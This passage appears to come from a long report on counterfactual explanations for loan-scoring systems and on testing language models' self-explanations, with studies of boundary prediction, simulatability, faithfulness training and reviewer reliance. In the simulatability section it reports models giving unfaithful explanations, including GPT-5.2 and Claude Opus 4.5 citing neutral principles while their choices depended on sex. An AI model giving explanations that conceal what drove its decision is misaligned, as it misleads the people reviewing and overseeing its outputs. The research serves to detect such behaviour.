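The argument is sound, although it matters less for a rule like the bank's. Compared with the standard values above, the applicant's income lowered the score by 0.8 points, debts by 0.9 and late payments by 1.0. If the memo also gives the 1.5-point shortfall, the officer can see that no single input accounts for the refusal but any two together do. This works because the rule is a plain sum. In models where the effect of one input depends on another, the officer would have to test combinations of inputs.

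### When one input depends on another

The £58,750 figure assumes that debt payments stay at 45% of income, which would be about £26,400 a year. The applicant pays £18,000, so the calculation adds more than £8,000 a year in debt payments that nobody proposed.

To correct this, the program has to change the facts about the applicant and recalculate the model's inputs from them. With payments fixed at £18,000, D is 1,800/I, and the condition for approval becomes

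−1 + 0.08I − 108/I − 1 ≥ 0

Multiplying by I gives 0.08I² − 2I − 108 ≥ 0, which holds once I reaches about 51.3. The applicant needs an income of about £51,300, rather than £58,750, because extra income raises the score directly and also lowers the debt percentage, to about 35% in this case.

The original figure was a valid counterfactual about the system, since the rule does recommend approval for an income of £58,750 and debt payments of 45%. But it overstated how much more this applicant would have to earn. An officer who relied on it and then learned about the £12,000 in rental income would conclude that a total of £52,000 was still too little and might drop the matter, even though the rule would recommend approval.

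The distance formula makes the mistake hard to notice because it counts the lower debt percentage as a second change. This gives the realistic answer a distance of 1.93, compared with 1.56 for the unrealistic one. If we count only what changes in the applicant's life, the extra £11,300, the realistic answer's distance is 0.94.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat inputs as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model is difficult to build, and that one use of counterfactuals is to help people look for errors in their data, where the errors can reasonably be treated as unrelated. The second argument works for the late payments, because a mistake there doesn't change the debt figure. It doesn't work for income in the bank's system, because the software calculates the debt percentage from income, so an error in income carries over to the debt percentage.

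The bank's case needs only arithmetic. Most dependencies are harder to specify, because someone has to know, for example, how a second job would affect an applicant's ability to pay bills on time. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of suggesting that someone get a higher degree and become younger. They filter out such answers after the search, using causal constraints. A filter can discard the £58,750 answer, but it can't supply £51,300 instead unless the search has already found it.

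Inputs can also be unrealistic in ways that no simple constraint captures. Wachter and colleagues compare their method with research on fooling image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier mislabel a picture. Mathematically, these altered pictures are also counterfactuals, but they lie slightly outside the range of real images. A condition that relies on such an input may reveal a weakness in the model without giving an officer reason to doubt the recommendation on an ordinary file.

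### Changes that no applicant could make

Counterfactual tools make it easy to limit the advice to things an applicant can change. DiCE lets its user set a permitted range for each input or list the inputs that may change. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) mentions race as an input a user might lock. But locking race can also prevent a reviewer from seeing that the system's decisions depend on it, which could be the system's most serious fault.

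Suppose another lender uses the bank's rule but takes off 0.4 points if the applicant is a woman. A woman with an income of £40,000, debt payments of £8,000 and two late payments scores −0.4, and the system recommends refusal. A man with the same record scores 0 and is recommended for approval. With sex locked, the tool reports that she would have needed to earn about £43,700 to be approved. This is true and useful to her, but the officer sees an applicant who narrowly missed the threshold and can't tell that she would have been approved if she were a man.

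Allowing the search to change sex may not reveal whether the model depends on it. DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1, and the rise in income is only about 0.3, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would still return the rise in income. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the system's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not, although all of them came from the same network.

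The officer, or whoever audits the system, should therefore change only the recorded sex and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, the system has used sex in this case, and the bank needs to find out why. If it doesn't change, the auditor should still check whether the score did, since the same penalty could decide a closer case. This test would miss a model that disadvantages women through something associated with sex, such as part-time work. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical comparisons are the best way to find systematic bias.

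Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, defend impossible changes on similar grounds. They argue that if a model's training allowed it to treat age as something that can decrease, an explanation of the model should allow that too. They also warn that changing someone's race or sex in the data depends on contested assumptions about what those categories are. The run shows only how the model's output changes when one entry changes, not how a person's life would have gone if they had been born a different sex.

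### How many to show, and how long they last

A single refusal can have many true counterfactual conditions, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh write that a complex model may have thousands. Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model because each is a direct output of the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that someone still has to choose which ones to show, and that a selection of true statements can mislead.

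Two or three conditions are probably enough for the officer if they involve different facts. The memo could give the income of £51,300 and the debt payments of £8,000, and add that clearing the late payments would not be enough.

These conditions hold only for the current model. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) describes the classical methods, including DiCE, as designed for fixed trained models. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the constant in the rule changes from −1 to −1.2. An applicant who has cut debt payments to exactly £8,000 would then score −0.2, and the system would again recommend refusal.

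A bank advising an applicant can add a margin. If it asked for a score of 0.2 under today's rule, the applicant would need to reduce debt payments to about £6,700, which would still be low enough after this particular change. But the applicant would have to pay off more debt than the current rule requires, perhaps for nothing. An officer reviewing today's recommendation doesn't need the margin, because the question is what today's model would have done. So the memo and the letter may need different figures.

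### Objections to counterfactuals as advice

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to the view that the best explanation is one the applicant can act on. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Age counted most and was also the nearest change. A bank that reports only the debt and income gives usable advice but conceals the main reason, which the applicant might have been able to contest.

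They argue that such advice also shifts responsibility. In another of their examples, fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials in breach of the safety rules. Perhaps the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there. The tenants could do this, but it is an absurd explanation to give them. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan has a similar effect, and it also assumes that the teacher could change careers.

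Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's final objection is that a bank that can generate thousands of true conditions can pick those that make its system look fair, and can show different ones to the regulator and the applicant. They call this explanation hacking. It resembles "p-hacking" in the social sciences, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. They recommend that developers "pre-register" their methods by recording their assumptions and selection rules in advance and keeping to them even when the results are unwelcome.

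They consider the objection that people want advice and should get it. They accept that banks may offer advice, provided that the bank calls it a recommendation and always includes an explanation meant to help people understand the decision. To the objection that every true counterfactual gives some understanding of the system, they answer that one remote condition gives very little, and that people need the core reasons.

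This is the weakest part of their argument, because they admit that they have not solved the problem of finding the core reasons. Choosing the input with the greatest weight doesn't solve it, since Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this input may have no effect on the decision. In the bank example, three pairs of inputs each explain the refusal, and nothing in the rule makes one of them the real reason. But the argument against hiding age doesn't depend on a theory of core reasons, because a bank can test every input, including those the applicant can't change, and disclose the ones that alter the result.

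Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals work as advice. Their participants played career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses over three semesters so that the student could reapply successfully as soon as possible. They saw either a counterfactual, which was a CV that would have succeeded, or "reason codes", which listed the three most important skills in order. The algorithm did not take the course timetable into account, so in some tasks the courses in the counterfactual would take three semesters when another plan would have worked in two.

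| Explanation | Successful applications | Average semesters when the timetable clashed with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 72.3% | 2.36 |

About 100 people took part in each experiment. A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the success rate, and when the timetable clashed with its advice, most people followed the advice and lost time. Two counterfactuals improved the success rate but did not remove the delay. About three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals in both experiments. When the timetable fitted the advice, participants finished slightly faster with a single counterfactual than with reason codes, in 2.00 semesters compared with 2.08.

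The clash was built into the task, so the result shows that counterfactual advice can fail in this way, not how often it does. The participants were online workers using an artificial dataset, not people whose own applications had failed. The averages in the right-hand column also include only successful applications. Reason codes produced faster successes but, in the experiment with two counterfactuals, more failures. Someone who can wait but can't risk another refusal would be better off with the two counterfactuals.

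Some of these objections matter much less when the reader is a reviewer. The officer wants to know whether the facts on file are right, so it makes no difference whether the applicant could easily earn more or change careers. The memo also does not shift responsibility to the applicant just by stating a threshold, but it would if the bank reused its advice tool's settings and left out age and sex.

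Explanation hacking applies fully to review, because the officer usually sees only the conditions that the bank's software has selected. The bank should set the selection rule before it sees the case and keep a record of the other conditions the search found. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh go further and want to move away from tools that let people explore counterfactuals in real time. That seems too strict for an officer who has just heard about the rent and wants to run the score again with £52,000. The officer is testing one specific fact, and logging each run would reveal anyone who kept trying changes until they found a convenient one.

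The bank's rule leaves out the relative who guaranteed the loan, just as the employer's algorithm left out the course timetable. An officer who reads "approval needs £51,300" may therefore check the applicant's income carefully and never ask about a guarantor. Upadhyay and colleagues did not study reviewers, so we can't tell from their figures how common this is. Listing the rule's three inputs next to the condition in the memo can reduce the risk, because the officer can then see that a guarantee is not among them.

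## Getting counterfactual conditions from a language model, and testing them

The bank's scoring rule is a formula that a program can search. Suppose the bank replaces it with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file, including the relative's guarantee, and recommends refusal. The formula is gone, but the loan officer can ask the model what would have changed its recommendation. The reply might be, "I would have recommended approval if debt payments had been £12,000 a year."

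This reply is only a prediction. The model has not processed a file with debt payments of £12,000, so its prediction may be wrong. Testing it requires changing the figure in the file to £12,000 and running the model again to see what it recommends.

### Changes that are too large or too small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such predictions on tasks small enough to collect a model's answer to every possible input. One dataset had 1,920 people, covering every combination of age and education. The others had 1,600 houses that differed in floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and 1,936 patients who differed in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, judged whether each person earned over $50,000, whether each house cost over $1.5 million and whether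 each patient had heart disease. The researchers only wanted to find each model's decision boundary, so it didn't matter whether the answers were right.

The researchers then asked each model to revise each input so that the model would give the opposite answer. Validity is the share of revisions that changed the answer, which they could look up.

To measure how far a revision was from the original, they took the change in each input as a fraction of that input's full range and averaged the fractions. Excess distance is the distance to the proposed revision minus the distance to the nearest one that would have changed the model's answer. For example, suppose a house has one bathroom, in a dataset where houses have one to four. Adding a bathroom covers a third of the range, so with four inputs and the other three unchanged, the distance is about 0.083. If that is the smallest change that alters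 the model's answer, and the model proposes four bathrooms, its revision is 0.25 away and the excess distance is about 0.17.

| Task | Average validity, any change | Average validity, smallest change requested | o3's excess distance, any change | o3's excess distance, smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

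When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, the revisions that altered the answer usually changed much more than necessary. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most revisions didn't alter the answer, but the few that did changed little more than necessary. No model found the exact minimal change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

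The two errors would mislead the officer in opposite ways. If the model's output wrongly states that approval would have required no debts at all, the officer may not check whether the applicant has repaid the loan costing £10,000 a year. If it wrongly states that £12,000 would have been enough, the officer may spend an afternoon confirming a correction that wouldn't change the outcome.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. The models that reason at length before answering could pick the nearest of four candidates at least 98% of the time, so they could apply the distance measure. Unstable answers weren't the main problem either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B varied its answers only near its decision boundary, and 91% of its failed revisions failed under every wording.

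A more likely cause is that the models weren't predicting their own responses. The researchers read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning and found that the model treated the boundary as some other system's. Telling it to imagine its own response to each candidate raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

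### Edits to text, and larger models

Results on ordinary text are more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its judgement, and judged the edited text afresh.

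With a plain instruction, the smallest Llama model reversed its judgement on 3% of reviews and the largest on 82%. In the Qwen family, the reversal rate rose from 17% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Across both tasks and several ways of asking, each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the reversal rate.

These models were also told to change as little as possible, and the large ones probably did so much better than those in the earlier experiment because the task is easier. Changing "dull" to "engaging" leaves most of a review intact but moves it far past the boundary between negative and positive, much as four bathrooms did for the house. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, since nobody can list every possible review and find the nearest one that would change the judgement. The high flip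 rates therefore don't show that the models could locate their boundaries. A loan file contains both text and numbers, and a model might do well on "if the applicant had a permanent job" and badly on "if debt payments had been £12,000".

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model first list the words behind its judgement and then edit only those words. This prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits that best matched the evidence marked by human annotators also in 15. They conclude that the prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful, though their figures are mixed. The flip rate fell below that of the plain instruction in only nine combinations, and for a Llama model with eight billion parameters it rose from 80% to 94% on reviews. The conclusion fits the three largest Qwen models better,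 since their flip rates fell on both tasks, from 94% to 83% on reviews for the biggest.

None of the models in either experiment is current. The trend with size gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, so a bank would need to test its own model.

### Running the proposed changes

The bank should first ask the model for several changes that would clearly lead to approval, each to a different fact. It shouldn't ask for the smallest changes, because larger ones are more likely to work and a search can shrink them afterwards. The officer should also add some changes to test, because a model that relied on the applicant's sex may not suggest changing it.

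For each candidate, someone changes the fact wherever it appears in the file and updates any percentage calculated from it. The model then gets the changed file in a new conversation, with the same instructions. If the conversation still contained the model's earlier refusal or its statement about £12,000, its new answer might be shaped to agree with them.

As in the earlier tests of sources, the altered and unaltered files each need several runs, for example four with each of five wordings of the instructions. If the model recommends approval in 8 of 20 runs on the unaltered file, the original refusal was close to a coin toss, and the officer should know that before reading any explanation of it.

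Finally, the bank can search for the boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a value that leads to refusal and one that leads to approval. Here are some invented results for our applicant:

| Annual debt payments in the file | Why test this value | Runs recommending approval |
|---|---|---|
| £18,000 | Unaltered file | 1 of 20 |
| £12,000 | The model's first claim | 2 of 20 |
| £4,000 | A larger change the model proposed | 20 of 20 |
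| £8,000 | Midpoint of £4,000 and £12,000 | 6 of 20 |
| £6,000 | Midpoint of £4,000 and £8,000 | 17 of 20 |
| £7,000 | Midpoint of £6,000 and £8,000 | 11 of 20 |

The model's first claim was wrong. The recommendation changes gradually around debt payments of £7,000, so giving £7,000 as a threshold in a memo would be too precise. The memo could report that the system recommended approval in 17 of 20 runs with debt payments of £6,000 and in 6 of 20 with £8,000. Both shares are rough estimates. If the runs are independent, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true approval rate of about 64% to 95%.

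Halving the interval also assumes that the answer changes only once within it. The bank's old rule guaranteed this, because lower debts always raised the score. A language model might recommend approval at £4,000 but refuse an applicant with no debts for having too little credit history. Testing a few widely spaced values first would reveal a second change like this.

Some changes have no midpoint. If the model proposes replacing "agency contract since March" with "permanent post since 2019", the tester can run the file once with only the contract type changed and once with only the date changed, to see whether either change was enough on its own.

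Developers can automate part of this work. *iFlip* (2026) describes how a language model can revise its counterfactual over several rounds, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence and the words that most influenced it. The method balanced validity and minimality better than three existing methods. It also depended on stopping early, since any edits after the answer has changed are unnecessary.

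### Predicting the model from its explanation

A language model's explanation usually implies what the model would recommend under more than one change to the case. Suppose it writes that it recommends refusal mainly because of the applicant's debts, and that the late payments are a lesser concern. The officer would expect it to recommend refusing a similar applicant with the same debts and no late payments. If it recommends approving that applicant, the explanation was misleading, even if every fact in it was correct.

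Researchers call this property simulatability, meaning how well someone can predict a system's output on related cases. To measure what an explanation adds, they compare predictions made with and without it. Normalized simulatability gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 70% of the related cases correctly without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or 0.27, which means the explanation removed 27% of the reader's errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse. The baseline score without the explanation is important because many cases are easy. Anyone could guess that a bank will refuse an applicant with enormous debts, so the explanation shouldn't get credit for that prediction.

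Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this measure on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. The researchers gave five other language models the first case and the tested model's answer, then had them predict its answer to the second case, once with the tested model's explanation and once without it.

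Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' answers on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. The boundary experiment might suggest a worse result, but predicting an answer is a less strict test than locating a boundary. For example, "The debts are too high" helps a reader guess what the model will do with an applicant who has half the debts, but not whether the decision changes at £7,000 or £12,000.

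The gain varied a good deal by subject. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which left all five predictors wrong. These made up about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, and very small models had the highest rates. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who believed GPT-5.2's explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight both times, and would have had no reason to suspect that sex affected the choice.

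Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the errors, but probably not most. For one Qwen model, the researchers calculated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by a few points for the other four. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. That may be right, but explanations from other families still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The predictors apparently benefited mostly from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model could have written.

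### When people make the predictions

The predictors in that study were language models, and the same explanations may help people less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

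This should worry a bank, because the volunteers became much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time, an effect the study doesn't separate from that of the explanation. The sample was also small, and the improvement was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Language models making the same kind of prediction improved far more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. A bank that tests its explanations only on other models may therefore overestimate how much they help its officers.

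The volunteers' comments suggest that they guessed well when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again in the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail with no bearing on the next answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

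Yes-or-no answers are also easier to predict than written advice. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and checked whether its outputs on related inputs contained what each point would lead a reader to expect. The outputs contained 81% to 89% of the expected content for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical figure is less reliable because annotators found that the program used to split the explanations had divided only 57% of the medical ones correctly. Still, a bank whose model writes free-form advice to applicants shouldn't assume that results from approve-or-refuse decisions carry over.

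### Changing a detail that should not matter

An explanation should change when an important fact changes and stay much the same when an irrelevant one does. *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an article from the business software company Workday, reports that models often fail the second requirement. Workday's researchers altered the activity history behind a recommendation, for example by adding stray clicks, and compared the new explanation with the old one. Consistency averaged 0.51 out of 1, which Workday says means that explanations were substantially rewritten even after trivial changes.

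The underlying paper, *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports a weaker conclusion. It tested four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on invented shopping histories. Some of the changes to the histories were trivial, but others replaced up to half of a shopper's purchases with items from different categories, and a good explanation should change when the purchases change that much.

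The consistency score also measures wording more than meaning. It combines overlap in words, key terms and phrases with similarity in length. For word overlap, "late payments raised the risk" and "late payments lowered the risk" score 0.8, because they share four of their five words. "Late payments raised the risk" and "missed instalments made default likelier" score 0, although they make nearly the same point.

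Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues compare each explanation of a changed history with only one explanation of the original. Their procedure doesn't generate a second explanation of the unchanged history, so it's unclear how much of the rewriting would have happened anyway. Severe changes reduced consistency by only 1.7% more than mild ones. Workday takes this to mean that the models react to the presence of a change, not its size. The small difference would also fit a simpler account, that the models word their explanations differently every time.

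The idea behind the test is still good, and the bank can run a better version. It could change the branch where the applicant applied, generate 20 explanations each for the original and altered files, and have someone compare the reasons, ignoring the wording. If the debts are the main reason in 18 explanations of the original file and 17 of the altered one, the branch made no visible difference. If the main reason becomes late payments in half of the altered file's explanations, the bank has a problem, even if the recommendation is still refusal.

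### Training models to mention what changed their answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to explain their answers more faithfully. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wanted to help. If adding the word "secretly" makes the model say that Jordan wanted the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

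The training rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer, and for leaving out one that hadn't. The reward has to be based on the model's own behaviour, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. The score is the correlation, across many questions, between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion or none of them scores 0.

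With training, the scores of two eight-billion-parameter models rose from near 0 to as high as 0.664. A model would score about that much if it mentioned 83% of influential insertions and 17% of irrelevant ones, given equal numbers of each. Scores were similarly high on some types of question that were not in the training.

The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this about equally well, but were still poor at mentioning the same insertions in their explanations. Similarly, the models in an earlier section recognised ambiguous questions but answered them anyway. A bank shouldn't assume that a model that can identify an influence when asked will include it in a memo.

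The skill was also fairly narrow. Training on random words hardly helped the models disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion. Llama showed some transfer from random words to opinions but none from opinions to random words, and Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. If a supplier tells the bank that its model has had such training, the bank should test it with influences that matter in lending, such as an applicant's age or a broker's enthusiastic covering letter, because a good score on the kind of insertion used in training would be little evidence that the model discloses these.

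### Whether faithfulness is the right standard

The officer may not need a faithful explanation. A human colleague can give a good argument for refusing a loan without accurately reporting their own thinking, and the officer can judge the argument on its merits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defends part of this view. It suggests treating a model's explanation as an argument for the decision-maker to evaluate, valuable because it brings out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives.

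They also think the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models well, because the same input can produce different outputs, a missing comma can change an answer, and a model may answer from memory after a tester has removed the evidence. These difficulties are real, but the first two mainly show that one run is too few, and repeated runs with several wordings can measure the variation. The third is the problem discussed earlier with removing sources, and altering a fact is often a better test than deleting it.

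However, Herrewijnen and colleagues call usefulness for action "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Requiring faithfulness is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on what produced it.

I would resolve this by looking at what the reader wants to know.

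If the model gives two late payments as evidence of poor money management, the officer can weigh them against the 22 on-time payments in the same file, whether or not the late payments affected the recommendation. But if an applicant complains that the bank refused her because she is a woman, a persuasive argument about her debts doesn't answer the complaint. The bank has to rerun the file with the recorded sex changed and report how often the recommendation changed. A persuasive argument also isn't enough for the explanation that EU data protection law requires, which has to describe the procedure the bank actually applied.

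## How reviewers use citations, warnings and written rationales

The loan officer can prevent a wrong refusal only by opening the payslips and credit file linked from the memo, or at least by reading the memo with some suspicion. Researchers have tested how people use such material by asking them to accept or reject an AI system's answers. Most participants in the experiments below were lay people recruited online, and none were deciding on loans, so the effects may be larger or smaller for loan officers.

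### Explanations and links in a question-answering experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once. They could open the links but not search the web themselves.

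| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta's answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Adding links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When participants got both, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

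Explanations also made people more confident, as they did with Hong and Roth's volunteers. When the AI's answer was wrong, average confidence rose from 4.92 out of 7 with nothing added to 5.47 with an explanation, even though fewer people answered correctly with the explanation.

Whether to include an explanation seems to depend on how often the system is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a better system, they would answer more questions correctly with the explanation once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they would answer about 74% correctly with links and an explanation and 69% with links alone.

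But this gain comes entirely from participants agreeing more often with a system that is more accurate than they are. Someone who accepted every answer from that system would get 90% right without reading anything. A bank employs an officer partly to catch the other 10%. Adding an explanation made participants worse at this, lowering the share of wrong answers they rejected from 32% with links alone to 23%.

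Some explanations helped people notice errors by contradicting themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this, and 70% of participants agreed with those answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to show the officer the figures behind a percentage. If the memo gives debt payments of £18,000, an income of £40,000 and a debt percentage of 55%, the officer may notice that the percentage doesn't match the other figures.

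### How few people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks with links. Yet links reduced agreement with wrong answers, which raises the question of how they helped.

When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no links. By a rough calculation, a little under half of the improvement came from cases in which the participant had links but opened none.

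Kim and colleagues suggest that links encouraged slower, more careful thinking. If links had simply made answers look credible, they would have increased agreement with wrong answers. The timings only weakly support the suggestion that links slowed people down. People who opened a link spent 2.11 minutes on the question, while those who ignored the links spent 1.08 minutes, barely more than the average of about 1.02 minutes without links.

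The result may reflect who chose to click. People who already suspected that Theta was wrong had less need to open a link, and they would raise the score of the group that didn't click. The experiment can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because the researchers assigned links at random but participants decided whether to open them.

Even among participants who opened a link when Theta was wrong, 63% still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to a whole web page leaves the reader to find the sentence that matters, and a loan officer given a link to a 40-page loan file would have the same problem.

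People click even less in ordinary AI products. Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from their nine assistants, without mentioning the references to them. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for assistants with poor references. The study was preliminary, but the low rates are notable because the students were judging accuracy.

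People's reports of their own checking are much more encouraging. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods they named. The two results are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully claim to check sometimes. A bank that wants to know whether its officers open the credit file should therefore log each opening instead of asking them.

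### A full document, three passages or a written explanation

If people struggle to find the relevant sentence, showing them the passage should help. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 American lay people, who checked answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each participant judged five answers per article, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. One group could open the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keyword, and a third group got an explanation written by a language model.

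| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates and overall accuracy that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People shown passages caught about twice as many errors as people shown an explanation, but they also rejected more right answers and took about eight seconds longer per answer.

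Overall accuracy hardly shows any of this. It was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most of the answers being reviewed were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still scored well. A bank that compared two memo designs by overall accuracy could easily choose the one that lets most of the errors through.

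However, the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they often read one-sided arguments that they believed were an independent check. A model that really checked the answers might do far less harm.

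A loan memo can easily have the same defect. If the bank prompts its language model to explain why the system recommends refusal, the model will produce a case for refusal. If the bank then presents the memo as a review of the file, the loan officer is in much the same position as these participants.

Participants who read explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages. But they had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group. Surveying officers only about their trust in the memo could miss this effect.

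Passages worked best for simple facts. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. The passage group accepted fewer of these answers than the article group, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm them. In the loan case, an officer can confirm a late payment from a single line of the credit file, but needs the whole file to judge a claim such as "the applicant has managed credit poorly", which summarises years of entries.

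The researchers excluded articles for which participants mostly hadn't opened the aid, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The results therefore show what happens when people read the material, but not how often they would choose to read it.

### Evidence inside the same window

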